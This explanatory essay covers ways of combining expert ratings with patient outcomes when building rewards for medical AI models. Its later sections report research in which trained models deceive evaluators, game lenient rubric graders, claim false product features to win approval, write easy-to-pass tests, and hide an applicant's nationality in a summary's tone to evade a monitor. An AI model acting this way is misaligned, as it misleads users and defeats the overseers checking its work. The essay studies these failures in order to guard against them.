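Mixed supervision trains a model on both expert ratings and outcomes, under a stated rule for weighing them. Experts can rate thousands of answers in a few weeks, while outcomes are slow to arrive, noisy and often confounded. But experts may all share a mistake that outcomes can reveal, and the choice of rule matters most in that case.

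### Learning from experts where they are consistent

De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using experts' decisions for the cases on which they are consistent and outcomes for all the others. At the child-abuse hotline they studied, a worker takes each call and decides whether the agency should investigate, and the recorded outcome is the child's later removal from home. The training label for a call is therefore

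- the workers' decision, if workers decide such calls consistently
- the recorded outcome, if they don't

Consistency is hard to measure here because only one worker decides each call, so De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate it from similar calls. They first train a model to predict, from the information on file, whether a worker would order an investigation. A prediction close to 0 or 1 suggests that workers treat such calls alike, but it could also reflect the habits of one worker who took most of them.

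Suppose workers ordered an investigation after 96 of 100 similar calls. If 20 workers took five calls each, the 96% rate reflects a common practice. But if one worker took 85 of the calls and ordered an investigation every time, while colleagues did so after 11 of the other 15, the rate mostly reflects that one worker's decisions. Without that worker, it would be 73%.

Influence functions can tell these situations apart. They estimate how much a prediction would change if part of the training data counted a little more, which saves retraining the model without each worker in turn. For worker k and call x, the influence is roughly

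−∇p(x) · H⁻¹ · g(k)

Here g(k) is the gradient of the training loss on worker k's calls, which gives the direction those calls would move the model's parameters. H contains the second derivatives of the loss on all the data, and dividing by it accounts for how firmly the other calls constrain the parameters. Multiplying by ∇p(x) converts the movement into a change in the prediction for call x. The method counts a call as consistent if the prediction is confident, the influence comes from many workers, and few of them push the prediction the other way. Finally, the method merges the labels and trains the final model on them.

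De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on 46,544 referrals to the hotline. They found high-risk cases that workers recognized but that the removal label didn't fully capture, and the merged labels significantly improved the model's precision on those cases. In the 2025 *Management Science* version, they report better predictions than from outcomes or expert decisions alone, both for the hotline and in simulations of a clinical setting. The hotline result needs some caution because nobody recorded whether each child was truly at risk, so any test on those data has to compare the model's predictions with an imperfect label instead.

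In a simulation, researchers know the truth and can see when the method fails. When all the simulated experts shared a bias, the model trained on merged labels had an AUC of 0.602, compared with 0.795 for the model trained on outcomes alone. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The method used the experts' decisions because they were consistent, and discarded the outcomes that would have corrected them.

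De-Arteaga and colleagues warn about this risk themselves. Influence functions can show that 20 workers contributed to a prediction, but not whether all 20 learned the same rule on the same training course. For a medical reward model, the method would help find criteria approved mainly because of a few enthusiastic raters. It would not have flagged the use of compression stockings for stroke patients, because support for that practice did not depend on a few enthusiasts.

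### Correcting many ratings with a few outcomes

A developer can instead use ratings for every case and measure their error on a small sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the general technique with a machine learning model's predictions in place of ratings, but it works equally well with ratings from people.

Imagine that physicians read the records of 10,000 visits at which patients received a certain kind of advice, and estimate each patient's chance of recovering within two weeks. Their average estimate is 80%. The developer then picks 400 of the patients at random and phones them. The physicians had given these 400 an average chance of 79%, but only 70% have recovered. The correction is

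corrected average = average rating of all cases + average of (outcome − rating) in the sample

which gives 80% − 9% = 71%. The answer isn't simply the 70% from the phone calls, because the physicians' ratings show that the sample was slightly less promising than the whole group.

If the developer chose the sample at random and reached everyone in it, the corrected average has no systematic error, however biased the physicians are. A mistake that all of them share also appears in the sample, so the correction removes it, which is a big advantage over merging labels by consistency.

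The ratings can reduce the noise only if they track the outcomes, however. A later version, *PPI++*, multiplies the ratings by a factor λ in both parts of the formula, so that useless ratings can drop out instead of adding noise. With the best λ and far more ratings than outcomes, n outcomes are worth as much as n / (1 − r²) outcomes without ratings, where r is the correlation between the two. For 400 outcomes that gives:

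| Correlation between ratings and outcomes | Equivalent number of outcomes |
|---|---|
| 0.17 | 412 |
| 0.38 | 468 |
| 0.80 | 1,111 |

The first two correlations are those reviewers found between therapists' rated competence and patients' improvement. At a correlation of 0.17, thousands of expert ratings would let the developer make 12 fewer phone calls. The ratings would be nearly useless for estimating how many patients recover, but they could still be well worth having for other purposes, such as catching dangerous answers.

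To train a model this way, one applies the same correction to the training loss:

loss = average loss against all ratings + average of (loss against outcome − loss against rating) in the sample

On average, this equals the loss the developer would have computed with outcomes for every case. But the second term is noisy when there are few outcomes, and a large model may fit the noise. If treatment fails in only 2% of patients, phoning 400 patients would reveal about eight failures, too few to correct anything but a very large error.

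Correcting the overall average also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. If physicians overrate one treatment by 10 points and underrate another by 10, their average error is zero, but their estimate of the difference between the treatments is still off by 20 points. A reward model therefore needs a separate correction for each kind of advice, estimated from the outcomes of that advice. Those outcomes must also come from patients who got the advice for reasons unrelated to their health, or the correction will add confounding to the reward.

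The surrogate index is for developers who can't wait for the outcome at all. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into a prediction of the late one. They first take older data that contain both, and fit a function h(S) that predicts the long-term outcome from the early measurements S. Then they run an experiment, record only S, and estimate the effect as

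average h(S) with the treatment − average h(S) without it

They tested this on a job training program in California. Employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than when they used the nine-year data directly.

A developer could include physicians' ratings in S along with early symptoms, then score new advice by h(S). This assumes that the advice affects the long-term outcome only through the things in S, and that the relationship between S and the outcome is the same in the old data and the new. Both assumptions looked reasonable for heart attack survivors before CAST. Suppose records had shown that 3.0% of survivors with frequent extra heartbeats died, compared with 1.5% of those with few. An index built on these figures would have predicted that suppressing the extra beats would halve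 deaths. The drugs tested in CAST more than doubled deaths, because they also affected the heart in ways that the count of extra beats didn't capture.

Ratings can fail in the same way. If AI Consult led clinical officers to write fuller notes, and physicians rated fuller notes higher, a rating of 4 out of 5 would mean something different with the tool than without it. Prediction-powered inference would detect the change because it uses outcomes from the new advice, but the surrogate index would miss it unless the developer checked the index against long-term results.

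### Weighing each source by its precision

When experts and a trial both estimate the size of a benefit, statisticians commonly average the two estimates and give more weight to the more precise one. The weight of each is one divided by its variance, which is the square of its standard error:

combined estimate = (E / vₑ + T / vₜ) / (1 / vₑ + 1 / vₜ)

where E and T are the estimates from the experts and the trial, and vₑ and vₜ are their variances.

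Say that 25 physicians estimate how many extra patients per 100 will recover with a treatment. Their average is +4. Individual estimates typically miss by 5 in one direction or the other, so the average of 25 has a noise of 5/√25, or 1. A trial finds −1, meaning one patient fewer per 100 recovers, with a standard error of 2. The combined estimate is

(4/1 − 1/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = +3.0

The experts get 80% of the weight because their average looks twice as precise as the trial. But the calculation assumes that their errors are independent and cancel out. If all 25 learned from the same textbook, they may be too optimistic together. Suppose a shared bias of this kind has a standard deviation of 5. Its variance of 25 adds to the experts' 1, and the combined estimate becomes

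(4/26 − 1/4) / (1/26 + 1/4) = −0.3

The two sources and their estimates haven't changed, but the treatment now looks slightly harmful. For other amounts of shared bias, the same formula gives:

| Standard deviation of shared bias | Experts' weight | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | +3.0 |
| 2 | 44% | +1.2 |
| 5 | 13% | −0.3 |
| 10 | 4% | −0.8 |

The sign changes when the shared bias has a standard deviation of about 3.9.

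Hiring more physicians would make the first calculation worse, because it would reduce the noise but not the bias, which is the main problem. With 2,500 physicians, the noise would fall to 0.1, and a developer who ignored the bias would get a combined estimate of +3.99, giving the trial almost no weight. A developer who allowed for the bias would get −0.31 instead of −0.33.

Allowing for bias would change the reward substantially. Without the allowance, the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.9 and the probability that the treatment helps is 99.96%, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score difference of about 7.8 in favor of recommending it. With the allowance, the probability is 43% and the score difference is 0.3 against recommending it.

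So the method depends on a number that the ratings don't contain. A developer can estimate it from questions that good trials have already settled, by asking experts who haven't seen the results, or by using estimates they gave beforehand. The squared differences between the experts and the trials contain the experts' noise, the trials' noise and the shared bias. If the typical difference is 5.5 points, subtracting the two kinds of noise leaves

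5.5² − 1² − 2² = 25.25

which is a standard deviation of about 5. This works only if the settled questions resemble the new ones, and researchers tend to test the practices they doubt. An estimate from tested practices may therefore exaggerate the bias on the rest. If the experts are too optimistic on average, and not just wrong in both directions, the developer should also subtract the average error before combining anything.

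Even a single conflict can give a developer reason to suspect that one of the sources is biased. In the example, the experts and the trial differ by 5 points, and noise alone would produce a difference at least that large about 2.5% of the time.

The trial's result may not apply if it enrolled much younger patients than the person asking, and the developer can allow for that by adding to the trial's variance too. With an extra standard deviation of 4 for the trial and 5 for the experts' shared bias, the combined estimate goes back up to +1.2. This is similar to how GRADE treats indirectness, except that the developer has to state how large the error might be. Any such number will be partly guesswork, but leaving it out means assuming the bias is zero, which is a worse guess.

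### Letting clinicians propose and outcomes choose

Expert judgments and outcomes can also serve separate purposes. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* describes R-LLMC, a sepsis policy from November 2026. Clinicians' past decisions determine which treatments the policy considers, and recorded survival determines which of them it picks.

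Like the AI Clinician, R-LLMC chooses one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, trained to imitate clinicians on 39,425 recorded decisions, gives each combination a probability. The system draws eight candidates from these probabilities, often with repeats. A critic made up of three small neural networks then estimates how well the patient would do after each candidate. The critic's training reward was +1 for patients who survived their stay and −1 for those who died, discounted by 1% for each four-hour step before the end.

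The critic is least reliable for treatments that clinicians rarely gave, so it makes two estimates of every value. The system skips candidates whose two estimates differ widely, unless that is true of all eight, and chooses the remaining candidate with the highest value. A separate model writes the explanation afterward, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the dose.

A simplified case shows how far this can move from clinicians' habits. Clinicians choose treatment X 60% of the time, Y 30% and Z 10%, while the critic ranks Z first and X last. The system picks Z whenever at least one of the eight draws is Z, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁸. The full result is:

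| Treatment | Clinicians | After choosing the best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 2% |
| Y | 30% | 41% |
| Z | 10% | 57% |

A minority practice can therefore become the usual one if it has better outcomes. But a treatment that clinicians use 1% of the time would reach only 8%, and one that they never use would stay at zero. More draws give the critic more influence. With one draw the system imitates clinicians, and with very many it almost always picks the treatment the critic scores highest among those clinicians might use.

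On records of 500 patients not used in training, the system's estimated value was 0.881, compared with 0.667 for clinicians, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). In 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, the difference was only 0.058, and the interval included zero (−0.043 to 0.172). The gain was similar when the researchers replaced the language model with an ordinary numerical model that also imitated clinicians, so the gain came from selecting by outcome.

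The first result, 0.881, is almost certainly too good. The patients had about ten decisions each, so after discounting, a survivor counts for about 0.92. For the average to reach 0.881, only about 2% of patients could have died, but 15% actually did. No choice of fluid doses is likely to prevent most sepsis deaths. The researchers warn that their values aren't changes in mortality and that the estimates rely on a small part of the data. Some of their other figures support the warning because they fall outside the possible range of −1 to 1. Random dosing scored −1.498, and R-LLMC without its filter scored 1.022.

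A second estimation method gave R-LLMC a smaller lead, 0.685 to 0.567. The results are therefore mildly encouraging about the direction of the effect but provide little evidence about its size. Letting the critic choose freely from all 25 combinations did about as well by this second method, but its choices were much harder to check against the records. The first method caps extreme weights when a policy departs from clinicians' habits, and it capped 92% of them for the unrestricted critic, compared with 47% to 48% when clinicians' habits supplied the candidates. The clinicians' main contribution was therefore to keep the policy close enough to recorded decisions that it could be checked against them.

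### Adding rewards together

Developers of language models more often add several scores into a composite reward. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a reward to train HCC-STAR, a model for the most common kind of liver cancer. The model reads a patient's record, estimates the stage of the disease, ranks possible treatments, and predicts how long the patient will live.

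Cui and colleagues trained their model on data from about 30,000 patients in an American cancer registry, which records facts such as tumor size and months of survival. A language model expanded each entry into a realistic medical record. They first trained their model on worked examples, then used GRPO with a reward that combined correct answers, valid formatting, treatment ranking, survival prediction, brevity and the quality of the reasoning. The reward also checked intermediate steps, such as the grade of liver function, so the model couldn't earn the full reward by guessing the final answer. They kept the rewards for treatment and survival separate during the update because the two had pushed the model in different directions.

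The survival part rewards the model for predicting how long a patient will live, not for choosing a treatment that extends the patient's life, so it would not correct the treatment part if guidelines recommended the wrong thing. A model could recommend a useless operation because the guideline does, predict accurately that the patient will live eight months, and score well on both. The reference for ranking treatments was a list consistent with guidelines, so the reward still scores treatments by expert consensus even though it includes real outcomes.

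Cui and colleagues tested HCC-STAR on 6,668 patients from 12 Chinese hospitals. In what they call a hypothetical analysis, median survival was 51 months for patients treated as the model would have recommended, compared with 29 and 32 months under two established staging systems. A gap of about 20 months is surprising for a model trained to agree with guidelines. Patients well enough for surgery live longer than patients who can only have drugs, so the groups may have differed before treatment began, and the analysis can't show that following the model would extend survival.

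A reward could include a part that does score treatments by their results. The weights would then need care, because a part that varies little between answers has little influence, whatever its nominal weight. Consider two answers that recommend different treatments:

| | Experts' score | Estimated chance of a good outcome | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
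| Answer B | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

B would help four more patients in every 100, a worthwhile benefit in medicine, but A gets a much higher combined score. B would score higher only if the outcome had more than ten times the weight of the experts' score. Most advice changes results by only a few percentage points, while experts spread their scores across the whole scale, so with equal weights the experts' scores will usually determine which answer ranks higher.

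Dividing the expert score and the outcome score each by its spread within the group of answers would make them count equally, but it would also magnify differences in outcome that are only noise. Precision weighting handles this better because it accounts for the uncertainty of each estimate. A composite reward with fixed weights gives outcome data the same weight whether it comes from a large trial or a handful of patients.

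### Preferences from discharge summaries

When a patient leaves the hospital, a doctor summarizes what happened, including how the patient responded to treatment. The summary mixes outcome and expert judgment, and hospitals already have millions of them. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) turned such summaries into a reward.

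They used records of 25,370 intensive care stays. The language model GPT-OSS-120B read each patient's summary and scored the course of the illness from 1 to 5:

| Score | Course of the illness |
|---|---|
| 1 | died after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed |
| 2 | died after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | survived with severe unresolved complications |
| 4 | survived with partial recovery |
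| 5 | survived and recovered well |

It also gave the summary a relevance rating from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed about the treatment of sepsis. Tan and colleagues then paired patients with different scores and fitted a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. A pair's weight in training is the difference in scores multiplied by both relevance ratings. For example, a pair with scores of 5 and 2 and relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 2.16. A pair with scores of 4 and 3 and relevance ratings of 0.5 each gets 0.25.

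The reward model scores each four-hour decision, and the scores add up to a total for each patient. This total is more informative than survival alone, which does not distinguish a patient who walks home from one who leaves on dialysis. According to Tan and colleagues, the resulting policy was associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, with mortality comparable to that under outcome-based rewards. These results are also estimates from old records, and nobody has used the policy to treat patients.

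The scores may fail to expose a treatment that kills people if the doctors who write the summaries believe in it, even though every death scores below every survival. Suppose someone had applied the method to the patients in CAST. Doctors would describe survivors on the drugs as recovering well because their extra heartbeats had gone, and those patients would score 5. Survivors on placebo would still have the extra beats and score 4, and patients who died would score 1.

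If each treated patient is paired with an untreated one, then at CAST's death rates of 7.7% on the drugs and 3.0% on placebo, the treated patient has the higher score in 92% of pairs. The weights help a little, because a pair with a death in it has a larger gap in scores, but the total weight in favor of the drugs is still about four and a half times the weight against them. A small but common difference in how doctors describe survivors outweighs the deaths in the data. A developer could guard against this by removing the doctors' opinion of the treatment from the summary before scoring it, or by giving deaths much more weight.

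### When the experts agree

Two cases show the strengths and weaknesses of these rules. Stroke guidelines recommended compression stockings, which turned out to do more harm than good. Doctors were right to send pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, even though the records made asthma look protective.

| Rule | Stockings: the experts were wrong | Asthma: the records misled |
|---|---|---|
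| Follow experts where they are consistent | rewards stockings | rewards intensive care |
| Correct ratings with a sample of outcomes | stops rewarding stockings, given outcomes from a trial | may reward ordinary care |
| Weigh by precision | depends on the allowance for experts' shared bias | depends on the allowance for bias in the records |
| Clinicians propose, outcomes choose | drops stockings only if some clinicians already do | rewards intensive care |
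| Fixed composite | usually rewards stockings | usually rewards intensive care |
| Discharge summaries | rewards stockings if doctors credit them | unclear, since no such patient had ordinary care |

The rules that handle the asthma case well do so because they rely on clinicians' judgment, and they fail on the stockings for the same reason. Correcting ratings with outcomes removes any error that experts share, but introduces any error in the outcomes. It is the better choice when treatments were randomly assigned, but it is dangerous when the outcomes come from records of what doctors chose to do.

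Of these rules, only precision weighting can get both cases right, and it needs reasonable allowances for bias to do so. If stroke physicians had expected stockings to prevent 5 clots per 100 patients, with a noise standard deviation of 1, a developer could have combined this with the trial's result of 0.5 fewer clots and its standard error of about 1.2. The combined estimate would have been 3.2 fewer clots with no allowance for shared bias, and 0.7 fewer if the allowance had a standard deviation of 5. A benefit of 0.7 is smaller than the harm of about four extra adverse events per 100 patients that the stockings caused. In the asthma case, a large allowance for confounding would have kept the records from outweighing the doctors' judgments.

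To set these allowances, a developer needs outcomes for advice on which experts agree. If the developer collects outcomes only where experts disagree, which is the only place the rule of following consistent experts uses them, a mistake that every expert shares will never be tested. Some of the budget would be better spent checking a random sample of the agreed advice against good trials. If 5% of that advice is wrong, a sample of 60 recommendations has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. Suitable trials may already exist for many of these recommendations.

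## Which signal holds up better when a model is trained hard against it?

Training makes a policy more likely to write whatever scores well, including answers that score well by mistake. A reward can therefore be accurate for nearly all of the starting model's answers and still produce a bad policy. Expert approval and outcomes both score some answers too highly, but a policy exploits these errors in different ways.

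Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's answers has a flaw that raters overlook, and these answers score 1 point more than all the others. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, weighted by λ, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score / λ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Lowering λ means training harder:

| Penalty weight λ | Share of flawed answers after training |
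|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

A developer who read 100 answers before training would probably not have seen the flaw even once.

### Answers that convince without being right

A rater with little time can judge only how correct an answer looks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on such ratings, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes wrong answers more convincing. A small model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

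The training reward came from the public's preferences between chatbots. After training, evaluators approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but its accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. In a similar experiment on programming, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, and they more often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

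These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but the 2024 figures are a poor estimate of how large the effect is.

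### Reward hacking with rubrics

Newer evidence comes from training on rubrics, where researchers can compare the grader that supplied the reward with stronger graders that played no part in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. In one run, GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria an answer met, and in another the stronger GPT-OSS-120B did. Three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of these three on 83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

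Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share rose from 39% early in training to 65% at the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, which neither policy was trained on, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, improved until update 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by update 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

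The most common mistake was giving credit for a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one. In the insulin rubric, a lenient grader might give an answer credit for "gives safety monitoring instructions" when it tells the woman to check her blood sugar but not which symptoms mean it is too low. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

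Even with a better grader, the policy could still exploit the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models judge the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against its base model. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were more complete by 1.07 points, but less factually correct by 0.85 and less concise by 2.91.

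The likely cause is that the rubrics left out many of the ways an answer can go wrong. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other undesirable content. Experts who can list ten facts an answer should mention still can't list every way it might mislead. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. HealthBench is somewhat better balanced, with 22.5% of its weight on avoiding undesirable content, and criteria like the insulin rubric's eight-point penalty for fabrication help.

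All the judges in this comparison were language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once. They also didn't establish that the missing penalties caused the decline. Even so, a developer watching only the rubric score would have seen steady progress while the answers became less accurate.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a warning sign that takes little compute to measure. The policy writes some answers while it can see the rubric, and the developer measures how likely it would have been to write them without seeing it. While the policy is learning what the rubric asks for, the probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together. The developer should stop training when they stop converging. In all four runs, two medical and two scientific, this signal peaked within 100 updates of the peak in the stronger graders' scores. GPT-4o-mini's scores gave no such warning,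 because they kept rising until the end of training or very close to it.

### Verdicts that change from one grading to the next

An AI judge may also grade the same answer differently on different occasions. *RAR²* (2026), by Tencent's Hunyuan team and researchers at three universities, measured this by repeating each judgment several times. When they trained a small model on HealthBench, criteria that the judge graded inconsistently made up more than 40% of the training signal.

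For a single criterion, let q be the chance that the judge marks a given answer as meeting it. The variation in verdicts then has two parts:

variance of verdicts = variance of q between answers + average of q × (1 − q)

The second part is the judge's noise. If two answers have q of 1 and 0, the variance between them is 0.25 and there is no noise. If q is 0.6 and 0.4, the variance between them is 0.01 and the noise is 0.24. The total is 0.25 in both cases, so a developer who grades each answer once can't tell a reliable criterion from one that is nearly a coin toss. GRPO will reward one answer over the other either way.

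The method in *RAR²* estimates both parts from repeated gradings. It keeps a criterion only if real differences between answers probably account for at least half of the variance that remains after averaging the gradings. When the gradings were averaged but every criterion was kept, Qwen3-4B scored 46.2% on HealthBench and a larger model scored 69.7%. Dropping the criteria that failed the test raised these scores to 49.7% and 74.3%.

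Stable verdicts can still be wrong, however. A criterion recommending compression stockings for stroke patients, for example, would easily pass a filter for stability. When the judge always gave its most likely verdict instead of sampling one, it became more consistent, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. Under hard training, a consistent mistake is worse than noise, because noise partly cancels out over many updates.

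### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

Raters usually judge advice before anyone knows what it leads to, so their rating depends on what they expect to happen, and the advice itself can change that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters simulated consequences first. They call a rating given afterward hindsight feedback, and they compare two ways of valuing the same advice:

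- Foresight value is the average benefit that a person expects, using the probabilities they believe after the conversation.
- Hindsight value is the average benefit according to a world model, an AI model that predicts what will happen and hasn't read the conversation.

Suppose a shopper wants an 8K television, and there is a 20% chance that the one on offer is 8K. Buying it is worth +1 if it is and −1 if it isn't, and not buying it is worth 0.

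| Chatbot's answer | Shopper's belief that it has 8K | Shopper's choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20% | doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |
| Misleading | 90% | buys | +0.8 | −0.6 |

The misleading answer is rated higher than the honest one at the end of the conversation but lower in hindsight. The chatbot can change what the shopper believes but not the world model's probability. If the world model wrongly estimated the chance at 40%, the misleading answer would still have a hindsight value of −0.2. Errors in the world model can distort the reward, but the chatbot gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is.

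Liang and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B as a shopping assistant. The assistant could see each product's features, but the simulated shoppers had to ask about them. A larger model played the shoppers, rated the service and simulated what happened next. Utility was −1 for a purchase that failed the shopper's requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

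When the assistant trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while utility fell to −0.71. Since no purchase can have a utility below −1, at least 71% of shoppers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on hindsight ratings led to lower satisfaction (0.41) but higher utility (+0.18). When the small assistant model also served as the world model, utility was still +0.12.

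They then asked 200 people to shop with one of two assistants, both based on the newer Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service right after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
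| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants score almost the same in the first row, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. This is the most direct evidence that approval can fail under training, because the researchers knew the correct result of every purchase. But the shoppers didn't spend their own money, and the researchers chose the requirements for them.

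### What a simulated world leaves out

In the shopping experiment, a list of product features determines whether a purchase was good, but medicine seldom has such a list. A world model built on what many cardiologists believed in 1988 would have shown flecainide suppressing a patient's extra heartbeats and the patient living longer. Raters who saw that prediction would have approved of the drug even in hindsight. Hindsight feedback removes the incentive to mislead raters, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the raters and the world model share. Training on real outcomes could correct it, if the developer can deal with the noise and confounding in the records.

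The simulation also has to run long enough. Let γ be the weight a person gives to each period relative to the one before. Liang and colleagues prove that if a simulation stops after N periods, its error in comparing two policies is at most γ^(N+1) times the largest possible difference between them. With monthly periods, a one-year simulation could be off by up to 25% of that difference if γ is 0.9, and by up to 88% if γ is 0.99. One simulated year therefore guarantees little for a patient who cares about next year almost as much as next month. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture decisions with many stages, which would include most treatment of chronic illness.

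### Supervising the process

With an outcome reward, a policy can't score well just by sounding convincing. But it may produce the recorded outcome in a way that its overseers would reject or can't assess. Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for the research organization Ought, argued in 2022 that developers should therefore supervise the steps a system takes to reach its answer instead of the result.

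Their example is a person wondering whether to take iron supplements. A system could first clarify what benefit the person hopes for, then search for studies and check whether each was a randomized trial, whether its participants were similar to this person, and how large its risk of bias was. It would discard studies that failed these checks and summarize the rest. A developer can train and inspect each step without waiting to see how the person feels a year later.

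Ought prefers this approach because it works for questions whose outcomes nobody can collect in time, such as the effects of a vaccine decades from now, and because it gives the system no outcome measure to game. A sufficiently capable system trained on outcomes might find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the task. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that the history of machine learning favors training on outcomes, since systems trained end to end on results replaced carefully structured ones in image recognition and language processing.

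Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method. They were concerned about reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action brings no benefit until a later one exploits it. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. The two methods choose actions to maximize different sums:

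- ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, made before they see any result. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

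With ordinary training, the model scored higher than was possible without using nationality, because it had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, which the monitor did not detect. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an otherwise identical English teacher's with suspicion. With MONA, it made about the best decisions possible from the permitted information. In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so it earned a higher measured reward than with MONA but wrote worse programs.

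A medical model could do something similar. Suppose it interviews a patient, writes the notes and proposes a treatment, and a grader checks the treatment against the notes. Ordinary training could teach it to leave out a symptom that would make its plan look wrong. Under MONA, approval for the notes depends only on how good they look, so the model gains nothing later by leaving the symptom out. But it could still write notes that fool the overseer immediately, because MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues accept that it won't stop a chatbot from telling people what they want to hear.

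Hindsight feedback addresses that problem but can bring the other one back. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring a loan summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The policy learned to steer the copy's decision through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the results again. Simulated consequences are therefore safer for a single piece of advice than for a long task in which the policy can influence whoever acts next. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought developers didn't yet need MONA and should improve their monitoring first, but they expected monitoring to become insufficient as models grew more capable.

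### The limit on what approval can teach

The usual objection to supervising the process is that a policy can't learn anything its overseers don't appreciate. Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that human judgment imposes "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", as JikGuard's *AI has grown beyond human knowledge, says Google's DeepMind unit* reports. They want AI systems to learn from the consequences of their own actions.

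The standard example is the 37th move the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA would probably never have learned it. They add that a surprising move in Go could be trusted because the rules define winning exactly. When a reward might be wrong, you can't tell from the score whether a strategy that experts don't understand is a discovery or an exploit.

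Relying on approval also limits a model less than the objection implies, because people can often recognize a good plan that they couldn't have devised. An overseer can consult trials, commission research or ask a panel of forecasters before approving an action. But where experts share a mistake, approval rules out the correct answer along with the dangerous ones. For example, closer supervision by physicians who believed in compression stockings would not have taught a policy to leave them out.

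### Outcome rewards in a simulated clinic

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) compares an outcome reward with one that also rewards the process. Murphy and Saenz trained MedGemma, a small medical language model, on three simulated tasks. In the diagnostic task, the model asks about a patient's findings one at a time and then chooses an action, such as admission or emergency treatment. The outcome reward is the value of that action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 for each question. Because Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulator, they could calculate the best possible sequence of questions.

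The alternative, called a dense reward, gives extra credit whenever an answer reduces uncertainty about the patient's condition:

reward = value of the action − 0.03 × number of questions + λ × total reduction in uncertainty

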